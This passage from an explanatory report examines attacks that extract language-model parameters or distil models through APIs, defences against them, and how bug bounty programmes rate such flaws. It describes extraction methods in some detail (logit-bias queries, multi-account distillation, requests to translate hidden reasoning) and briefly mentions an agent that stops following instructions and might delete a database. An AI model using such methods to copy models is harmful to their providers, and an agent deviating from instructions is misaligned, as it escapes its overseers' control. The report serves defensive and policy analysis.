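$$\text{queries per logit} \ge \frac{\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 N}$$

If the logits span a range of 100 and an attacker wants to recover them for 300 tokens to 18 bits of precision, the minimum is about 3.0 queries per logit. Carlini and colleagues' best method needed 3.7. Returning only the chosen token slows extraction but can't stop it, because the choice of token still depends on the logits.

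At ten times the price, extracting the final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost about $80,000 instead of $8,000 and take several billion queries.

Many providers have since restricted their APIs further. Ellis and colleagues found that most commercial APIs now accept no logit bias, and Claude and much of OpenAI's GPT-5 series return no logprobs. OpenAI's reference page for one of its text interfaces still lists both settings, so protecting any model that accepts them depends on the 2024 change remaining in force.

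### Other ways to protect the final layer

Removing the logit bias setting would block every version of the attack that Carlini and colleagues carried out. But developers use the setting to keep answers within a required format, or to imitate fine-tuning by shifting a model's word choices. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other sampling settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could leak logits.

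A block-list, which lets callers ban tokens but not adjust their scores, would preserve some of these uses. But the later work on token rankings showed that callers can still recover an approximation of the final layer using bans alone, at least in a very small model.

A provider could instead add random noise to the logits. The noise must be the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, or the customer could average it out. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on GPT-2, ada and babbage by adding noise to logits they had already recovered and extracting the layer again. More noise makes the stolen weights less accurate, but it also makes the model's answers worse. For example, if the two most likely tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reverse their order 39% of the time. Khilar found that noise protects the weights better than it protects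 the hidden dimension.

Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt works because the attacker needs at least $h$ logits for each prompt to reveal a width of $h$. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 1,638 queries yields at most 8,190, which is too few to reveal a width of 8,192. The provider can't set the limit according to the model's real width, because anyone who discovered the limit could work out the width. The provider must also keep a record of every customer's queries. To stop an attacker from evading the limit with several accounts, it would have to pool these records, which creates a privacy risk because a refusal could reveal, for example, that somebody else had been sending the same prompt.

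The attack depends on a single linear step from a short hidden vector to a long list of logits, so a designer could put a non-linear step in between. The model would first expand the hidden vector to more entries than there are tokens, then apply a non-linear function, and then calculate the logits. The expansion has to be that large because otherwise the attacker could count the new vector's dimensions in the same way. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would have more than a billion weights, about eight times as many as LLaMA 7B's final layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it would have more than 10 billion. Customers would pay for the extra computation on every token.

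An easier change is to add false dimensions after training. The provider attaches extra columns to the final layer, perpendicular to the real ones, and multiplies them by random numbers for each answer. In the four-token example, the extra column could be (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0). Multiplying it by a random number close to 1 changes no logit by more than about 0.1, but the attacker now counts three independent directions instead of two. The false columns must be large enough to look real but small enough not to spoil the predictions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. This hides the model's size much better than its weights, because the real columns still lie within the space that the attacker recovers.

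### Protecting parameters and protecting behaviour

Parameter extraction works by solving equations, so a provider can block it by returning too few numbers or inaccurate ones, often with little effect on the written answers. Distillation needs only the answers, which are what customers pay for. To protect a model's behaviour, a provider therefore has to identify who is collecting answers on a large scale, make those answers less useful as training data, or withhold parts that customers can do without, such as the model's reasoning.

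Measures against distillation may do nothing to protect a model's parameters. For example, hiding the model's reasoning does not make its logprobs any less revealing. Monitoring can help against both distillation and parameter extraction, but only if it checks for the right pattern. Prompts collected for distillation can look like ordinary work, whereas recovering a model's final layer takes millions of queries with unusual settings.

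### Detecting extraction from traffic

In its February 2026 account of the distillation campaigns, Anthropic described how a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning can look innocent by itself. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic uses classifiers to recognise such patterns and other tools to link the accounts. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek, for example, had shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

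One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic responded partly by sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. It also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so honest applicants in those groups also face stricter checks.

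Mixed traffic is the problem that Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, set out to solve. Their detector judges batches of 1,500 queries. A small language model turns each query into a vector, so that queries with similar meanings have similar vectors. The detector then compares the new batch with batches of past queries known to be legitimate, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. If $\bar k$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries, then

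$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(\text{new}, \text{new}) + \bar k(\text{past}, \text{past}) - 2\,\bar k(\text{new}, \text{past})$$

If new and past queries cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is instead 0.8 among the new queries, 0.6 among the past ones, and 0.5 between the two groups, the result is 0.4. The detector needs no examples of attacks. It sets the threshold by comparing legitimate batches with each other and taking the value that 95% of the results fall below.

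Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published methods for copying models and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included chatbot conversations, news stories and film reviews. The table compares the new detector with PRADA, a 2019 detector by Juuti and others, and with Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual each query is. Liu and colleagues adapted both to work on batches.

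| Attack queries in the batch | Flagged by the new detector | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is well below the 5% that the threshold would suggest, probably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 comparisons, which makes it steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With batches of 1,500 queries, a service that gets 10 million legitimate requests a day would have about 20 false alarms a day. Each alarm applies to a whole batch, so someone still has to find out which queries caused it.

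These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. In each test, the legitimate queries it had to let through came from the same source as the ones it was trained on. The customers of a general-purpose model ask about all kinds of subjects, and their interests change with the news and the school year. Attack queries were also hardest to detect when they resembled normal ones in meaning, as the Wikipedia-based ones did. All four attacks tried to copy the model's behaviour, so the tests did not measure how well the detector would catch an attempt to recover parameters.

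### A honeypot of useless facts

Most monitoring systems lead to a block or a ban. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, instead propose leaving a suspected attacker connected and wasting the attacker's queries. They designed the defence for attackers who use software to pick out names and concepts from each answer and base the next queries on them.

For each subject, the provider prepares about 1,500 facts that are true but of little use. In medicine, one topic is humoral pathology, the obsolete theory that imbalances in bodily fluids cause disease. Dai and Dong trained a test model on the facts and kept only those that barely changed its performance. Each fact mentions three others in the collection, so an attacker who follows up on one fact keeps finding more.

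The system gives every query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence that mentions one of the useless topics to each answer and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

Dai and Dong tested this honeypot with GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy, on medical, financial and legal questions. The attacker could send between 100 and 2,000 queries. The honeypot reduced the copy's agreement with the target by 6.2% on average, without lowering accuracy for legitimate users.

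That is a small reduction for a defence meant to make the attacker's queries almost useless. Unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence that honest users are unharmed, because adding an irrelevant sentence about bodily fluids to a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. A student who asks a long series of questions beginning with "explain" shares many of the features the system uses to identify attackers. The honeypot works less well against attackers who don't base each question on the previous answer, which may include those who send variations of prepared prompts.

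### Sampling that gives many accounts the same answers

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that changes the random numbers used to choose a customer's answer, while leaving the model and its probabilities unchanged. A program normally produces these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The scheme calculates the seed from the topic of the question and how many questions the account has already sent on that topic.

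Suppose three accounts each ask the same question twice. Ordinary sampling would give six independent answers. Under the new scheme, all three accounts receive the same first answer and the same second answer. Each account's two answers are as varied as they would be without the defence, but someone who controls all three accounts pays for six answers and gets only two different ones.

In the simplest case, where every request is the same, $K$ accounts that make $T$ requests each would normally give the student $KT$ independent examples. The usual bound on the gap between the student's error in training and its error on new examples then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With shared seeds, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so for 50 accounts the bound is about seven times as large. When the questions vary, the effect depends on how many different topics the task covers.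 Shared seeds have little effect on a distiller who needs only one answer to each of a million unrelated questions, because few of those requests are duplicates.

Diao and colleagues tested the scheme on image generation, with requests spread over 50 accounts, and on mathematics and programming, with a large Qwen model as the teacher and three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students did worse in all three areas. The scheme is "lossless" for any single account, but honest customers may notice it if they compare answers, since two pupils who give a chatbot the same essay question could receive the same essay. The scheme also does not protect parameters, because the probabilities behind the answers stay the same.

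### Anthropic's figures from October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The figure applies to Claude's reasoning, not its answers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower".

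*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of the methods outside Anthropic's own post. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning because it is more useful to a distiller than the answers are. In the company's own test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning still scored 71.8%. The article does not report a score from before training, so it is unclear how much of that ability came from the summaries.

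The defences have three parts:

- Anthropic restricts what customers can do with earlier reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the record of a conversation that Claude works from. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to make Claude repeat its reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
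- Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. It says it has lost meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens of traffic, by turning distillers away.

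These measures also burden honest customers. Some developers had to change their software to comply with the new rules on conversation records. Radar Digital points out in *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) that a customer can pay for a legitimate request and get no response. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that would happen to 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests.

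The reduction is large even at the lower end of Anthropic's range, but 许's article gives it only as a ratio, without the token counts before and after. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a method it missed would make the result look better than it was. The figure also leaves out ordinary answers, so a distiller who switched from collecting reasoning to collecting finished code would count as a success for the defence.

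The remaining exchanges may still be useful to distillers. The same reduction would have left between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, while Zhang and colleagues improved a small student model with 10,000. Anthropic concedes that distillers can turn to less protected models, and it urges other companies to adopt similar defences.

### OpenAI's tests and the cost of hidden reasoning

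In an internal OpenAI test described by O’Shei, attackers trying to extract the reasoning behind a model's responses to earlier prompts succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a news brief written by an AI model, reports that success in extracting the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. It also says that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. This kind of test measures how well a model resists the attacks the testers thought of, whereas Anthropic's figure reflects what real distillers managed to take.

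Some of OpenAI's methods resemble Anthropic's. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether the instructions a model sends to outside software contain its reasoning.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. Reasoning is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it often contains the first sign that an autonomous agent has stopped following its instructions. A customer who sees that sign in time can stop the agent before it deletes a database, for example, but a summary might leave it out.

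## How bug bounty programmes rate parameter extraction

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after researchers told them about the final-layer attack. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately.

### From a report to a payment

A programme's scope lists the products that researchers may test and the kinds of flaw that count. A report outside the scope normally earns nothing. The company assigns each report within scope a severity class based on the harm an attacker could do. It then looks up the reward for that class in a table, and often adjusts it for how well the researcher has documented the flaw.

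Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers reports on the company's AI assistant, is a typical example. The version of 20 October 2026 classes flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. A Critical code-injection flaw, which lets an attacker run their own code on the service, earns $30,000, and an Important one earns $20,000. Low flaws earn nothing, and a researcher who leaves out required details gets a tenth of the usual amount.

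The payment depends on the type of flaw as well as its severity class. For example, a Critical authentication flaw earns $20,000 instead of $30,000. Microsoft puts model extraction in its top severity class but pays much less for it than for other flaws in that class.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI companies' rules for reporting flaws. They took the companies from product lists kept by the market analyst Gartner, then searched for each company's rules on its website and on the platforms that host bounty programmes. About 40% paid for reports, 16% had published rules but paid nothing, and 36% offered no way to report a flaw.

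Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws explicitly. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 pieces and sorted them by subject. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 pieces to check the method, and they agreed closely. The table shows how often the policies placed some of the main types of flaw in or out of scope. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into material that a model reads, and jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

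| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Model extraction was in scope in 90% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%. Piao and colleagues think companies accept reports of model extraction because it puts their intellectual property at risk. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

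The 90% is a share of only ten mentions, so at most ten of the 264 companies had written anything about model extraction. The count also doesn't separate conditional from unconditional acceptance. Piao and colleagues name Google among the first companies to accept model extraction, in 2023, but Google accepted it only if the extraction was exact. Tramèr and colleagues had copied models from commercial services for a few cents seven years earlier.

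Of the programmes that paid for AI flaws, 33 published their rewards. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a conventional one. The study doesn't give separate figures for model extraction.

A company that never mentions AI may still consider a report. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host programmes for other companies, have added the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of language-model risks, to the categories a researcher can select. Piao and colleagues point out that the company may reject a flaw even if the researcher can select a category for it.

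### Five companies' terms

Google published criteria for AI flaws in October 2023. Two years later, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate programme for such flaws. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) reports the programme's rewards, and the news site VPNHub reports its condition for model theft. Microsoft's paid programmes rely on its severity classification for AI systems.

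0DIN, a Mozilla programme, buys reports about other companies' models and lists its prices in its *Program Scope*. The remaining two are the safety programme OpenAI (2026) launched in March and the policy Anthropic publishes on HackerOne.

| Rules and date | Condition for model extraction | Class or reward (US dollars) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 | "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model | In scope, no amount given | Jailbreaks out of scope |
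| Google's AI programme, October 2025 | Complete, detailed and confidential parameters, according to VPNHub | Up to 5,000, according to McDade | Attacks that alter a user's account or data: up to 20,000 |
| Microsoft's classification, as of June 2026 | Ability to "infer or extract the architecture or weights" with sufficient accuracy | Critical if the weights are confidential, Important if they are for general internal use, Low if public | Extracting another user's confidential input: Important |
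| Microsoft's Copilot programme, October 2026 | As in the classification | Critical 8,000; Important 4,000; Low 0 | Critical code injection: 30,000 |
| 0DIN, as of June 2026 | "Extracting or deducing a model's learned parameters and architectural details" | Severe: 15,000 | Jailbreak of a model's safety rules: 500 to 1,000 |
| OpenAI's safety programme, 25 March 2026 | Flaws that expose proprietary information; weights not named | No amount announced | Jailbreaks out of scope |
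| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code; model extraction not named | No amount listed | Jailbreaks out of scope |

### Google's change from exact to complete

In 2023, Google said its bug bounty programme accepted reports of model theft because AI models often contain sensitive intellectual property. An attack qualified only if it extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, and the architecture alone was enough.

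The condition reported for the 2025 programme mentions only parameters, which must be complete. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives "exposed Google APIs" as an example of a flaw that could allow such theft. This sounds more like an interface left open by mistake than a way to work out weights from a model's ordinary answers. Google may therefore have been thinking mainly of weight exfiltration, although the condition as reported would also cover complete extraction through queries.

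Google's AI bug bounty programme pays the most for attacks on users. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, altering a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products such as Search and Gemini, and up to $15,000 in the next tier. Leaking sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both. According to McDade, model theft earns up to $5,000, as do flaws that help attackers phish for passwords. RAND's figure for the cost of training Gemini Ultra is about 40,000 times the maximum reward for model theft.

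Bonuses for an exceptional report can raise the $20,000 to $30,000. If they apply equally to model theft, its maximum would be $7,500.

Someone who steals the weights by breaking into a server might earn more than $5,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a single panel reviews all reports and pays the highest reward from either the abuse or the security table. The panel could therefore reward the break-in as a conventional security flaw. A researcher who used only ordinary queries would have no break-in to report, so the $5,000 limit probably matters most for extraction through an API.

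Google uses the term "model extraction" more broadly when describing threats to its business than it does in its bounty programme. In February 2026, it accused commercially motivated actors of trying to clone Gemini, in one case by sending more than 100,000 prompts. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that Google calls this model extraction and considers it theft of intellectual property. A new method of cloning Gemini this way would not meet the bounty programme's condition, because a model trained on Gemini's answers contains none of Gemini's parameters.

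### Microsoft's top class and its smaller reward

Microsoft introduced its classification in August 2023. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* treats reading stored weights directly, for example from a badly configured storage account, as ordinary information disclosure. Inferring weights by interacting with the model falls under a newer category, inferential information disclosure, which also includes attempts to reconstruct training data.

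Microsoft rates the severity of model theft by how confidential the weights are. It classes data as Highly Confidential if disclosure would do significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers, and as Confidential if the harm would be moderate. Model theft is Critical for weights in either class, even though Microsoft rates most flaws that expose Confidential data in its online services as only Important.

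The programme rates the theft of weights above some losses to users. It rates reconstructing confidential training records and extracting another user's confidential input as only Important. It rates a prompt injection that steals a user's data as Critical only if the victim doesn't have to do anything, such as click a link.

The rewards follow a different order. The Copilot programme pays $8,000 for a Critical case of inferential information disclosure, or $800 if the report is incomplete. It pays the same for prompt injection, but $12,000 for ordinary information disclosure. A researcher who found confidential weights in an open storage account could therefore earn 50% more than one who worked out the same weights from the model's answers.

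Microsoft launched the programme in October 2023 for its Bing chatbot. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* lists inferring a model's secrets, or inferential disclosure, among three categories that carried the top reward. Since then, the programme's maximum reward has doubled, while the reward for inferential disclosure has fallen by nearly half. The programme's revision history records changes to the award table but includes no reason for this reduction.

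Other Microsoft programmes cover parameter extraction too. An invitation-only event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 offered up to $8,000 for it. Digital Watch's *Microsoft expands rewards for reporting AI vulnerabilities* describes a programme for business software that pays up to $30,000 overall and includes model stealing in its classification. In December 2025, Microsoft made all its online services eligible for bounties by default, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025).

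Microsoft asks researchers in its Copilot programme to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The original Bing chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's models, so the $8,000 is most clearly available for extracting one of Microsoft's own.

### 0DIN, OpenAI and Anthropic

0DIN pays 15 to 30 times as much for a model's weights as for a typical jailbreak. The reason, according to 0DIN's *Security Boundaries*, is that an attacker with the weights could clone the model, redistribute it without permission, and study it for weaknesses to use in other attacks. These would mostly harm the model's owner. Mozilla, which runs 0DIN, doesn't own most of the models on the list, so the high rating doesn't simply reflect the value Mozilla places on its own property.

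0DIN's definition covers both extracting and deducing weights, which would include inferring them from the model's answers. But in its only example, the attacker exploits the servers that run the model and then builds a near-identical replica. 0DIN links this class to "Model Theft" in the 2023–24 OWASP list. It gives no equivalent in the 2025 list, although it cites that list for its other classes.

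0DIN's list of eligible models also seems to be missing some exceptions. It excludes weight disclosure for BLOOM, whose weights are public, but not for Meta's Llama 4 models, whose weights anyone can download from Meta. 0DIN probably wouldn't pay $15,000 for those weights.

OpenAI's safety bug bounty programme accepts reports of two kinds of leak: model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and flaws that expose other proprietary information. Weights seem to belong to the second kind. It makes sense to name reasoning explicitly, because people who distil models want it. OpenAI also runs a separate security programme and may move reports between the two.

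Anthropic's programme focuses on infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Parameter extraction doesn't clearly belong to either category, because the attacker uses the model's responses but the flaw may be an API setting that reveals too much.

A company may exclude jailbreaks from its general programme and still consider them important. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 in a separate programme for new techniques that make its models answer a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI offers $25,000 for one jailbreak that works on all five of its biological safety questions. Both amounts are higher than any listed reward for model extraction.

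### A report that recovers only the final layer

Suppose a researcher sends each programme a report on a confidential language model. Using only the API's responses, the researcher has found the model's exact hidden dimension and recovered its final layer up to an unknown square matrix, as Carlini and colleagues did with two OpenAI models. The rest of the model remains secret.

Google's 2023 criteria would probably exclude the report. The weights are not exact because of the unknown matrix. Even if the width is exact, the criteria require the exact architecture, which also includes the number and type of layers. The condition reported for 2025 is even less favourable because it requires a complete set of parameters, not one layer.

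Google changed its API in response to this attack, which Carlini and colleagues disclosed two months after Google published its 2023 criteria. The company evidently considered the leak worth closing, although its criteria, read literally, would have given an outside researcher no reward for reporting it.

Microsoft's classification is more open to interpretation because it covers inferring a model's weights without specifying how many. The attacker must achieve sufficient accuracy, and the numerical error in the stolen layers was tiny. On that reading, the finding would be Critical and could earn $8,000. But Microsoft's example of model theft is a functionally equivalent copy, and a final layer alone cannot answer prompts. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It could reasonably accept or reject the report, and would probably refer the researcher to OpenAI if the target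 were an OpenAI model.

0DIN's definition is the most favourable to the researcher. Read literally, its "Weights and Layers Disclosure" class would pay $15,000 for a report that discloses the final layer, because the definition doesn't require the whole model. However, 0DIN's stated reasons for the high rating weigh against that payout, because nobody can clone or redistribute a model from its final layer alone.

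At OpenAI, eligibility would depend on whether the extracted information is proprietary. OpenAI has in effect treated the hidden dimension as proprietary by asking Carlini and colleagues not to publish it for two GPT-3.5 models. A new way of finding such numbers would therefore fit the programme quite well, but the announcement does not indicate the reward.

Anthropic's rating of a parameter extraction report would depend on whether it saw the leak as a flaw in its API or as an issue with model responses. The original attack wouldn't work on Claude, because Anthropic has never offered logit bias. Testing a new version could conflict with Anthropic's research guidelines, which tell researchers to avoid tools that generate substantial traffic. Extracting a layer takes millions of queries, but finding only the width takes far fewer, so that part of the report would be easier to produce within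 the rules.

### Reasons for a lower rating

None of these companies explains why it pays less for model extraction than for some other flaws, but their rules and their comments on related flaws suggest several possible reasons.

Microsoft and Google probably pay less for model extraction than for attacks on users' accounts because extraction mainly harms the provider and doesn't directly expose anyone's messages or money. Microsoft states that its bounty programme aims to find flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers". TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google defines its most serious category by harm to a victim's account or data.

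This argument is weaker for models that protect people. Guidance for Microsoft's engineers by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) considers models that detect spam, malware or network intrusions. An attacker with a copy of such a model can privately test malicious files on it until one goes undetected, then send that file to customers who rely on the original.

Another possible reason for low rewards is that known attacks recover only part of a large model. Google accounted for this in its 2023 criteria by excluding imprecise extraction, and Microsoft's accuracy requirement has a similar effect. This is a good reason to pay less for a partial result, but it doesn't explain a low reward for a complete one, the only result that Google's 2025 condition accepts.

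A provider may also find it hard to fix a flaw that consists of ordinary, permitted queries. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as writing that other problems with models are unsuited to bug bounties because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has made a similar point about jailbreaks. Neither company applied the argument to parameter extraction, and the final-layer attack counts against it, because Google and OpenAI made that attack much more expensive by restricting two API settings.

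The argument is stronger for distillation, which needs only the answers that customers pay for. But a problem that can't be fixed completely may still deserve a reward. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as often inherent in a product's features. Google holds that such features often shouldn't be switched off, but need protections that make large-scale exploitation harder. Limiting the number of queries is one such protection.

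The last argument for a low rating is that a thief can get most of what they want by distillation. This is an inference, since no programme in the comparison gives it as a reason. It makes sense for a competitor who wants a useful model but doesn't need an exact copy. It is a poor reason to rate complete parameter extraction low, because the real parameters would also reproduce abilities that the provider blocks and behaviour that distillation fails to copy.

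Piao and colleagues suggest that companies may sometimes pay less for AI flaws because these flaws are easier to find. That may be true of jailbreaks, but it cannot explain the bounty for extracting a complete set of parameters, because nobody has yet done this to a commercial language model through its API.

### The case for a high rating

The main argument for a high rating is that the loss would be permanent. A company can restore an altered account or reset a stolen password, but it cannot take back weights once someone has copied them. Fixing the API would only prevent further theft. To make the stolen copy less valuable, the company would have to train a better model, which could cost many millions of dollars.

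Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker can also use the copy to prepare further attacks entirely offline, where the provider's monitoring can't detect them. If the copy is of a general-purpose language model, the attacker could run it without the provider's safeguards. These risks go beyond commercial loss and support the top ratings that Microsoft and 0DIN give complete extraction.

Few public incidents involve this kind of theft. Piao and colleagues found that model theft and adversarial examples together made up less than 10% of the reported AI incidents linked to companies in their study. This is weak evidence of how often such theft happens, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and undetected thefts and flaws that companies fix quietly are unlikely to appear in it.

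All these arguments concern complete or nearly complete recovery. A company that reserves its highest class for that result will hardly ever have to pay out for it, at least for large models attacked through an API, so it makes little practical difference whether it offers $5,000 or $15,000. How much a researcher must recover to qualify matters more, because it determines whether researchers have any reason to report the partial leaks they can find.

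Reports of partial leaks are also the most useful to a provider, because it can still close the leaks before anyone recovers the rest of the model. Microsoft already rates the severity of model theft according to how confidential the weights are. It could also base the reward on how much of the model a researcher recovers, paying something for an exact hidden dimension and more for a whole layer.

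Researchers also have to pay for their queries. Extracting the final layer of one GPT-3.5 model would have cost roughly $8,000 before OpenAI restricted its API. Microsoft's highest reward for model theft would only just cover that, and Google's would fall about $3,000 short.
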